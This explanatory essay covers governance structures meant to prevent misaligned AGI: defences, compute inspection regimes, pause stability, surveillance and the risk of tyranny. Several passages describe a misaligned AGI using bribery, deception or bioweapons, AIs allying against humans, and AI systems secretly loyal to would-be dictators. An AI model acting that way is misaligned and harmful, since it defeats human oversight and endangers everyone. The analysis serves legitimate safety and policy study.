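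Early access still gives software makers about half a year to find flaws before open models catch up in cyber capabilities and anyone can search for those flaws without outside supervision. That may be enough for a company that updates its machines every week, but many organisations take much longer. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 hit more than 200,000 computers through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier.

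Biology is harder to defend because the human immune system can't be updated overnight. Much of what people call biological defence is prevention, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins on a computer. Screening programs missed many of them. After developers updated the programs, the new versions caught about 97 percent of the variants most likely to work. The repair was quick because the weakness was in software, but it doesn't help if a seller doesn't screen orders.

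Once a pathogen is spreading, the response may come too late. Scientists designed the first Covid-19 vaccines within weeks of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but Western regulators authorised none until December. Vaccine developers now aim to cut this to a hundred days, but if infections doubled every five days and nothing slowed them, they would still grow about a million-fold in that time.

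Air filters, masks and germ-killing ultraviolet light work without anyone knowing which pathogen is coming. They also don't have to reach everybody, because an outbreak shrinks once protection blocks more than 1 − 1/R of the transmission, where R is the number of people each infected person would otherwise infect. That is two thirds if R is 3, and 93 percent if R is 15. This kind of defence can therefore work despite many gaps, whereas a ban on building the pathogen fails if one laboratory ignores it.

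Protecting people indoors would do much less against a pathogen that doesn't need people to spread. Mirror bacteria might grow in soil and water, so this protection would not save crops or wild animals, and it is hard to see a defence that would.

In the long run, defence therefore looks more promising for software than for biology, because defenders can repair the software under attack, while biological defence depends on physical equipment that people have to install beforehand. A misaligned AGI could also choose between the two, or use bribery and deception instead. If it had ten separate ways to attack and each defence worked 99 percent of the time, all ten defences would hold only about 90 percent of the time.

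### Buterin's proposal to favour defence

Assadi doubted that people could do much to shift the balance. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks they can choose which technologies to develop first. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc", where the d stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic. He wants faster progress on protection against physical attack, disease, hacking and misinformation. He prefers tools that protect people without requiring anyone to decide who is good and who is bad. An air filter, for example, protects against both natural and artificial viruses and gives its maker no power over its users.

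The main objection is that defences may take too long to build. Millions of buildings would need new ventilation, while a new AI model can spread in a day. In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), Buterin accepted that defence might not be ready if superintelligence was only a few years away. He first suggested making those who use, deploy or develop AI legally liable for the harm it does. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI machines would contain a chip that needed new signatures every week from three international bodies. The signatures would work for all machines or for none, so the bodies could not favour one owner over another.

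Even one of the best-known advocates of decentralised defence keeps a global off switch in reserve. The switch would be a controlling structure, although a limited one, because it could only stop everyone at once, not single out an enemy. It would also depend on every maker of advanced chips building in the lock, which somebody would have to enforce.

Buterin and his critics also disagree about what defenders could do by then. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) includes a scenario in which a misaligned AI kills humanity with biological weapons in 2030. That July, Buterin objected that the scenario gives the attacker astonishing technology while everyone else's defences barely improve. But in the scenario, the American and Chinese AIs have already allied with each other and people rely on them for security, so his objection is a better criticism of a story with only one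 advanced side. Better filters might still have helped if someone had built and tested them before handing security over to the AIs.

### Who pays, and whether that is control

Protection often benefits people who don't pay for it. Suppose a ventilation system costs its owner 3 and prevents losses of 10, only 2 of which would fall on the owner. The owner won't buy it, though everyone together would gain 7. A government can pay the difference between the cost and the owner's benefit, or make the system compulsory.

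Governments do not reliably pay for defences. In April 2025, the contract for running the main public catalogue of software flaws, which security teams worldwide use, came within a day of lapsing before the US government extended it. That August, the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which can be redesigned faster than other kinds.

Defences also need constant updates, and those who supply the updates gain power. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The company was not trying to control anyone, but someone who took over its update system could have chosen which computers to crash.

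Whether a defence amounts to control depends on whose behaviour it has to change.

| Measure | Who has to comply | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and secure software for oneself | Nobody else | Money |
| Compulsory filters and updates | Owners of buildings and computers | Ordinary national law |
| Screening of DNA orders | Every seller of synthetic DNA | Rules in every country with a seller |
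| Shutting down a rogue AI abroad | Its host and its host's government | Consent, or force across borders |
| A ban on a weapon with no defence | Everyone able to build it | A controlling structure |

The first two rows need no power over AI developers. The fourth has the same difficulty as Critch's emitters, since somebody has to decide when to fire on another country's machines. Defence avoids that decision only if people can safely leave a rogue AI running where it is.

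### Defence and the four questions

1. Whom does the act make powerful? Filters and secure software make nobody powerful. An AI that searches for flaws tells its owner about them first, and the owner could use them instead of reporting them. The plan to outbuild every attacker could make one country or company stronger than all the others together.

2. What must happen next? People have to install the defences before the first serious attack, cover every route an attacker could take, and keep up as attacks improve. If AIs do the defending, they must not share the attacker's faults. The hardest part is the timing, since attackers may get better tools well before buildings and old computers are ready.

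3. What then holds the danger down? For every attack that the defences can absorb, they do so themselves, and nobody has to be in charge. This is the clearest exception to Mayer's claim. For a weapon that nothing can stop, the proposal falls back on a ban and needs an enforcer after all.

4. Who could misuse it, and who could end it? A system that watches networks for rogue AIs can also watch people, and whoever controls the updates can disable what they were meant to protect. Ending the protection takes no decision at all. A government only has to let the funding lapse, and it may not discover the mistake until somebody attacks.

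## How strong the later structure must be, how long it must last and how it can be limited

Good defences would leave a controlling structure with less to do, but nobody can promise a defence against everything. If a structure has to stop people from building a misaligned AGI, it must detect a forbidden project, confirm that the project is forbidden, stop it, survive opposition from whoever wanted it, and correct its own mistakes.

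The structure must succeed at all of the first three tasks to stop a violation. If its inspectorate detects 95 percent of violations but its governing council agrees to act on only half of those, it stops fewer than half of all violations. The last two tasks conflict, because a structure that its enemies can't overturn may also be impossible for its supporters to repair.

### What nuclear inspectors can and can't do

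The closest existing model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has safeguards agreements with more than 180 states and spends less than €200 million a year on them from its regular budget. Its inspectors count nuclear material, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. They assume a state needs roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium for a first bomb. A state could turn that much separated plutonium into a weapon within weeks, so they aim to notice within a month if it goes missing. An AI inspectorate would need a similar rule, because it has to find a violation before the violator finishes.

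Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited only the sites that states had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme partly in buildings next to ones they had visited. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that allows access to undeclared sites at short notice, but states may choose whether to sign it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency can't stop a violator by itself. Its board of 35 states can report one to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't add up. North Korea refused them access to two suspect sites, expelled them ten years later, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the problem, but the agency couldn't make North Korea comply. In June 2025 the board declared Iran in breach of its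 obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. The bombing damaged the sites, which inspectors couldn't have done, but it also left inspectors knowing less about what remained.

AGI would be harder to inspect than nuclear material for two reasons. Inspectors can detect plutonium by its radiation, but a chip training a dangerous model looks much like a chip training a harmless one. Also, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspection only as far as they choose, and an AGI inspectorate would mainly have to inspect two of them, the United States and China.

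### Four designs compared

Stronger designs do better at stopping violators and worse at correcting themselves.

| Task | Inspectorate backed by states | Treaty enforced by a jointly built AI | World government | Ruling AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Good at declared sites, weaker at secret ones | Fast wherever the members connect it | As good as its police | Probably the best |
| Decide | Slowly, with vetoes | Fast, within the treaty's wording | By vote or decree | At once, on its own judgement |
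| Stop | Only through willing states | As far as the members have equipped it | By police everywhere | Probably anywhere |
| Survive opposition | A great power can walk out | Hard to undo if well built | At risk from revolt or secession | Perhaps nobody could remove it |
| Correct errors | Members can reform it or leave | Only if the treaty allows changes | Depends on free elections | Only if it accepts correction |

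A jointly built AI would solve the veto problem, because the members would settle in advance what counts as a breach and what happens after one. But each would fear that another had hidden a flaw in it, as the contestants did in the disarmament program that Assadi described. The members would also have to reliably align an AI strong enough to overrule a great power, and if they could do that, they would already have solved much of the problem that the treaty is meant to give them time to solve. This design therefore suits a late stage of the process better than an early one.

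A world government could decide without asking each state's permission. Bostrom suggests that a global institution might keep nuclear weapons in reserve against any state that tried to rebuild an arsenal. A ruling AI might do the first four tasks better than any government. The outcome would then depend on whether its makers had given it the right aims, or at least a lasting willingness to let people change them.

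The inspectorate is the weakest of the four, and its failures would be the easiest for people to correct. Whether it is strong enough depends largely on how big a project must be to be dangerous.

### A limit that has to keep falling

Training the strongest models takes many thousands of chips in buildings that are hard to hide. Many proposals therefore limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would make training illegal above a specific limit. These limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

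A fixed limit on computation will not work for long, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. Their central estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given point on that scale falls by a factor of six each year.

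Suppose a treaty sets its limit at 10²⁶ operations and is meant to keep excluding the same capability. The last column below assumes that 16 H100 chips perform about 10²² operations in a week and that a secret training run can last three months.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Limit after five years | H100s needed to reach it in three months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | about 12,000 |
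| Threefold | 4 × 10²³ | about 50 |
| Sixfold | 1.3 × 10²² | 2 |
| Ninefold | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 1, in under three weeks |

Inspectors can find a building with 12,000 chips, but fifty chips would fit in a small server room and two would fit under a desk. An agency that began by visiting a few hundred data centres would eventually need access to offices and homes.

These rates are very uncertain. The sixfold estimate has a range from no fall at all to a fiftyfold fall each year. When Ho and colleagues looked only at the models with the most efficient algorithms, they estimated a ninefold fall, with a range from threefold to fortyfold. To separate the effects of better algorithms and bigger computers, they had to know how much a model gains from computation alone, but they had enough data for only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Two of the families imply a fall of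 four- or fivefold a year, and the third implies twentyfold. They also had to assume that the rate is the same for small and large training runs. If the fall were fiftyfold a year, then after five years a single chip could reach the limit in about five minutes, which is a good reason not to extrapolate the top of the range.

Unless progress in algorithms stops, though, the uncertainty is mostly about when the limit will reach a given level. Ten years of threefold annual progress would lower it as far as five years of ninefold progress. The limit must stop falling somewhere, since every capability requires some computation, but it may not stop soon. If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, as Carlsmith estimated, it performs about 10²⁴ in thirty years, so human ability can be reached with about that much computation, leaving out the work that evolution did beforehand.

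*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's technical governance team, starts lower to leave some room. It would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and have inspectors monitor anything above 10²². Reaching the lower figure would take 16 H100s about a week, so a hobbyist wouldn't exceed it by accident. If the ban's threshold had to fall with the sixfold trend, it would reach the monitoring threshold after about two and a half years.

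The draft would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. If researchers then needed two years to gain what they now gain in one, a limit of 10²⁶ would fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after five years, and a secret run would take about 140 chips instead of two. But somebody would have to monitor what researchers read, write and discuss, which is far more intrusive than counting chips. Most treaties that lasted would probably need some restrictions on research and would also have to police smaller and smaller amounts of hardware.

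A limit on training also misses some of the danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that much of it will probably come from running or further training models that already exist. Anyone who has downloaded a strong open model can start from that model. The draft treaty sets a separate, lower limit on further training, but to enforce it, inspectors would have to know what people were doing with quite small numbers of chips.

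Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026, July version) believe the agreement would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today. They add that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will doesn't yet exist. The longer that will takes to form, the more intrusive the eventual agreement will be.

Smaller projects also finish sooner. If inspectors have a 50 percent chance each year of discovering a secret project, they will catch a three-year project about 88 percent of the time, but a six-month project only about 29 percent.

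### How long rivals would keep to a pause

Chips can shorten the time available. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project recommends but does not predict, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. They pause the most advanced development in 2035. Each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips, and large training runs take place only in audited data centres. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) asks how long two rivals would voluntarily keep to such a pause.

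In the model, one country is six months behind the other when both pause. If the lagging country cheated then, it would need about twelve months to catch up, because much of its earlier progress came from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months. After two years, the lagging country could catch up in under six months by cheating. The leader would have less time to notice and respond, so deterring cheating would take more monitoring.

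Once the catch-up time drops below about 6.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to at least one of the two parties. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents the pause from starting. The pause in *AI 2040* is supposed to last 60 months.

Gan presents these numbers as an illustration. The model also leaves out the harm a country may fear from letting a rival's inspectors see its secrets, which would make agreement harder. However, time runs out because the stock of chips keeps growing, so an agreement that also limited new chips would allow more time. That limit would be a greater burden on the members, because hospitals and companies run their ordinary AI systems on the same chips.

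### Watching everybody

If dangerous projects became small enough for one person to carry out, the inspectors would have to watch individuals. In Bostrom's "high-tech panopticon", an extreme version of this, everyone wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to AI systems that classify the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed, and can speak to the wearer or send a drone or the police. Nobody may take the tag off except in places with enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts and hides identities until an investigation needs them, and other people and machines watch the officers.

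Bostrom calculates that if the system cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1 percent of world output, but he doesn't show that anyone could run it for that amount. For today's population, $140 per person would total more than $1.1 trillion a year, thousands of times what the IAEA spends on safeguards.

Checking false alarms could use up the whole budget by itself. If the software wrongly flagged each person once a year and an officer needed ten minutes to check each alarm, the world would need about 760,000 officers, each working 1,800 hours a year. At one false alarm per person per week, it would need nearly 40 million, and paying each of them $29,000 a year would take the entire budget. Bostrom expects the system to pay for itself by nearly eliminating many crimes, but this too depends on the system working as he describes.

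Bostrom's panopticon is meant to stop weapons that one person can build by hand, and it suits AGI less well. A tag can record what its wearer types, which is why Bostrom thinks the authorities wouldn't need to break anyone's encryption, but it can't record what an AI agent does overnight on a rented computer. As AI systems take over more of the research, watching people reveals less, and the structure has to monitor the machines. This may be better for privacy than for safety, because a monitor built into every advanced chip needn't record anyone's conversations but has to recognise dangerous computations.

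Bostrom considers building the system in advance and leaving it on standby, since a new danger might allow only days to respond. He admits that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", a ready-made system that someone could switch on to oppress people. But he suggests that building the system carefully in calm times could carry less risk of tyranny than building it hastily during a crisis.

### Pressure from inside

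Some people hope that removing every rival project at once would avoid this growing surveillance and give the remaining project as much time as it needs to build a safe AGI. Thomas Cederborg, who studies what an aligned AI should aim at, argues that the project might still have very little time.

He asks readers to imagine that nearly everything goes well. A group of people with enhanced intelligence builds a limited AI that uploads them, ends the danger from all other projects, and keeps everyone in the group sane. If a majority of the group votes for it, this AI will let them launch a second, far more powerful AI that would act on its own authority over the whole world. A majority can also take away members' votes, in case an enhancement goes wrong.

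The group has enhanced itself in stages, and the latest generation discovers that the process has changed its values. The others may take away this generation's vote if they find out, and if it waits, the next generation will probably have different values again. It has good reason to push for an early launch while it can still influence the details. Its members are the most capable in the group, so they may well persuade the rest. The group then launches an AI whose aims nobody has examined properly, even though nobody outside is rushing it.

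Cederborg thinks that people skilled at making an AI pursue a given aim may be no better than others at seeing what is wrong with that aim. His example is a version of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. In this version, delegates representing everyone negotiate over what the AI will do. The negotiation rules gave a large advantage to people who want to hurt others for its own sake, and nobody noticed this for years, although the proposal was fairly well known.

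The same pressure can arise in ordinary politics. Suppose a launch needs two thirds of the votes in a world referendum, and the side in favor has 70 percent but is losing a point a year. In a little over three years it will no longer have enough votes to launch, even if the enforcer has given humanity a thousand years.

The replies to Cederborg were mostly about the term "pivotal act". One reader answered that something that doesn't buy ample time isn't a pivotal act. Another disagreed and cited Arbital's example of fifty uploads, which counts as pivotal even though it isn't certain to succeed. A third thought people may be unable to tell beforehand whether an act will be pivotal. Cederborg changed his title because the old one implied that launching the limited AI had been good.

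None of this answers the argument, which shows that an early launch is possible but not that it is likely. Cederborg grants that the changed generation might confess and accept the consequences. Different rules would also weaken its motive to launch early. The limited AI could guarantee that nobody loses their vote for admitting to a change of values, or could refuse to launch anything until ten years after a vote. But even if the structure had defeated all its rivals, its founders would have to write such rules into a constitution before they knew which faction would want to break them.

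### When the structure itself is the danger

People fear a controlling structure mainly because the wrong people might run it, or because good leaders might change for the worse. If a singleton goes bad, there is no outside society to step in or to show its people that life could be different. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might reduce this danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it. He also mentions two other drawbacks, an extra layer of bureaucracy and the risk of war if somebody tries to create a singleton by force. He still thinks it more likely than not that humanity will eventually form one.

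Surveillance adds risks even without a coup. Bostrom expects that people who believe everything they do is recorded may become guarded and conventional, and that an intolerant majority could deny unpopular groups any refuge.

The economist Bryan Caplan asked in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) why totalitarian states have not lasted longer. Some lost wars. In others, such as the Soviet Union, new leaders no longer believed in the system, partly because they could see that freer countries were richer. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies and no freer, richer neighbours. Caplan, who called his figures guesswork, put the chance that one would arise within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more at 5 percent. He lowered this to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and raised it to 25 percent if only one country remained. The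 250-fold difference shows how much he thought the existence of other countries matters.

AI could remove the other weakness, the succession of leaders. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution run by AGI could keep the same aims for millions of years. Human institutions change because people die, forget, and interpret their founders' words differently. An AGI could store an exact record of its aims in many places, compare the copies, and repair any that had changed. It could also keep uploads of the founders and ask them what they had meant. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman see little that could end it from within or outside.

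The argument depends on people being able to build AGI that reliably pursues a chosen aim, so it applies to a world where they have already solved much of the alignment problem. In that world, a treaty enforced by a jointly built AI could last as long as people needed it, but it could also remain in force long after that.

A small group might take over such a structure sooner. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, points out that would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI could replace these people. The danger is greatest if AI systems obey only the head of an institution, if they have secretly been made loyal to someone else, or if only a few people have access to the most capable systems.

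Human staff protect an institution partly because any of them can expose a plot to seize power. If a plot needs a thousand people, and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, it has about a 0.004 percent chance of staying secret. If it needs only ten people and many obedient machines, the chance is about 90 percent. The tireless, incorruptible inspectors that would suit an AGI treaty would therefore also suit a usurper, as would Shulman's inspection teams of loyal uploads.

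### Whether the limits would hold

People who want a controlling structure without a tyranny usually propose to limit it in one of four ways.

Narrow scope is the most natural limit. The structure would govern dangerous AI and leave taxes, borders and everything else alone. This could work well at first, because the IAEA shows that states will let outsiders inspect one industry without giving up the rest of their sovereignty. But once two chips are enough for a forbidden project, an agency that may look only for such projects may look almost anywhere. Narrow scope is therefore a good safeguard for a few years but becomes a poor one over a few decades, as the number of chips needed falls.

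Divided authority guards against a single person giving the order. Suppose five bodies share the power to shut down a project. In any year, each body has a 10 percent chance of coming under the control of someone who wants to abuse that power. Each also has a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing to act in a real emergency.

| Rule for acting | Chance in a year that abusers can act | Chance of failing to act in an emergency |
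|---|---|---|
| Any one body is enough | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority rule does far better than either extreme, but it still isn't good enough for a century. With one real emergency a year, it has about a 58 percent chance of failing at least once in that time. The table also assumes that the five bodies fail independently, but if they all rely on AI from the same company, one hidden loyalty could capture them together. For this reason, Forethought recommends that governments buy AI from several suppliers.

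Bostrom suggests using the technology itself to divide control. Under what he calls structured transparency, a surveillance system would run only if several independent parties gave permission, and each official would see only the information their task required. He thinks cryptography might make this possible, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

A related plan from the AI Futures Project would distribute power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). This protects against tyranny because several strong parties can resist one that abuses its power. But it also makes the treaty harder to keep. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of twelve, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

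States can send their own experts to check an international inspectorate, and can withdraw if they find that its officials have been spying for a rival. A world government or a ruling AI would have nobody outside it who could do this. The nearest substitute is an internal body with its own staff, money and computers, but a dictator would abolish that body first. Auditors could also test enforcement AIs for secret loyalties before anyone gives them real powers, but today's tests for hidden aims are unreliable, and whoever planted the loyalty would know which tests to expect.

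If a structure lapses unless its members renew it, a would-be tyrant needs their consent to keep it and can't rely on their inertia. But an expiry date can fail if members are content and make the structure permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a limit of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. An expiry date can also end a useful treaty when members quarrel. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no new treaty to replace it.

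How long the structure lasts depends largely on who must agree to renew it. Suppose five great powers vote every ten years, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of voting no. If renewal must be unanimous, the structure has a 77 percent chance of surviving each vote and a 46 percent chance of surviving three. If a simple majority is enough, it almost always survives, but two powers that have come to see it as a tyranny can't end it.

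### How it could end

A commenter on Mayer's essay warned that people must eventually be able to stop the machines that destroy GPUs. A structure that can't be ended would keep blocking AGI even after somebody learned how to build an aligned one. Humanity would have avoided a disaster but lost most of the value of its future, including the medicine, wealth and knowledge that a safe AGI could provide.

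The controlling structure could end safely once a cheap safe method or good defences had made it unnecessary, or once a well-tested AGI could do the remaining work with less intrusion. Somebody has to judge whether one of these conditions holds, and the officials whose jobs depend on the structure are poor judges. The founders could give the decision to scientists chosen by many countries and publish the tests in advance.

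Lifting the controls in stages would limit the harm from mistakes. The agency could raise the computing limit tenfold, watch what happens for a year, and lower it again if necessary. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the AI Futures Project's scenario as "keeping the whole thing reversible". The agency can restore a lower limit only while inspectors still know where the chips are. It can't recall model weights that somebody has published in the meantime, so it should permit training a model well before it permits releasing it.

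Waiting until AGI is perfectly safe would be a mistake if the controlling structure is also dangerous. Suppose that lifting the controls today carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and that research cuts this risk by a fifth every year. Suppose also that the structure has a 1 percent chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny. The best time to lift the controls is then after seven years, when doing so still carries a risk of about 4 percent and the chance of avoiding both disasters is about 89 percent. Waiting thirty years would reduce the risk from AGI almost to zero, but the chance of avoiding both disasters would fall to 74 percent.

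If the structure had only a 0.1 percent chance a year of going bad, it would be worth keeping for about seventeen years, and the chance of avoiding both disasters would rise to nearly 98 percent. Better safeguards against abuse therefore allow more time for research. If the research makes no progress, waiting does not help, and the structure only adds its own danger to the one it was holding back.
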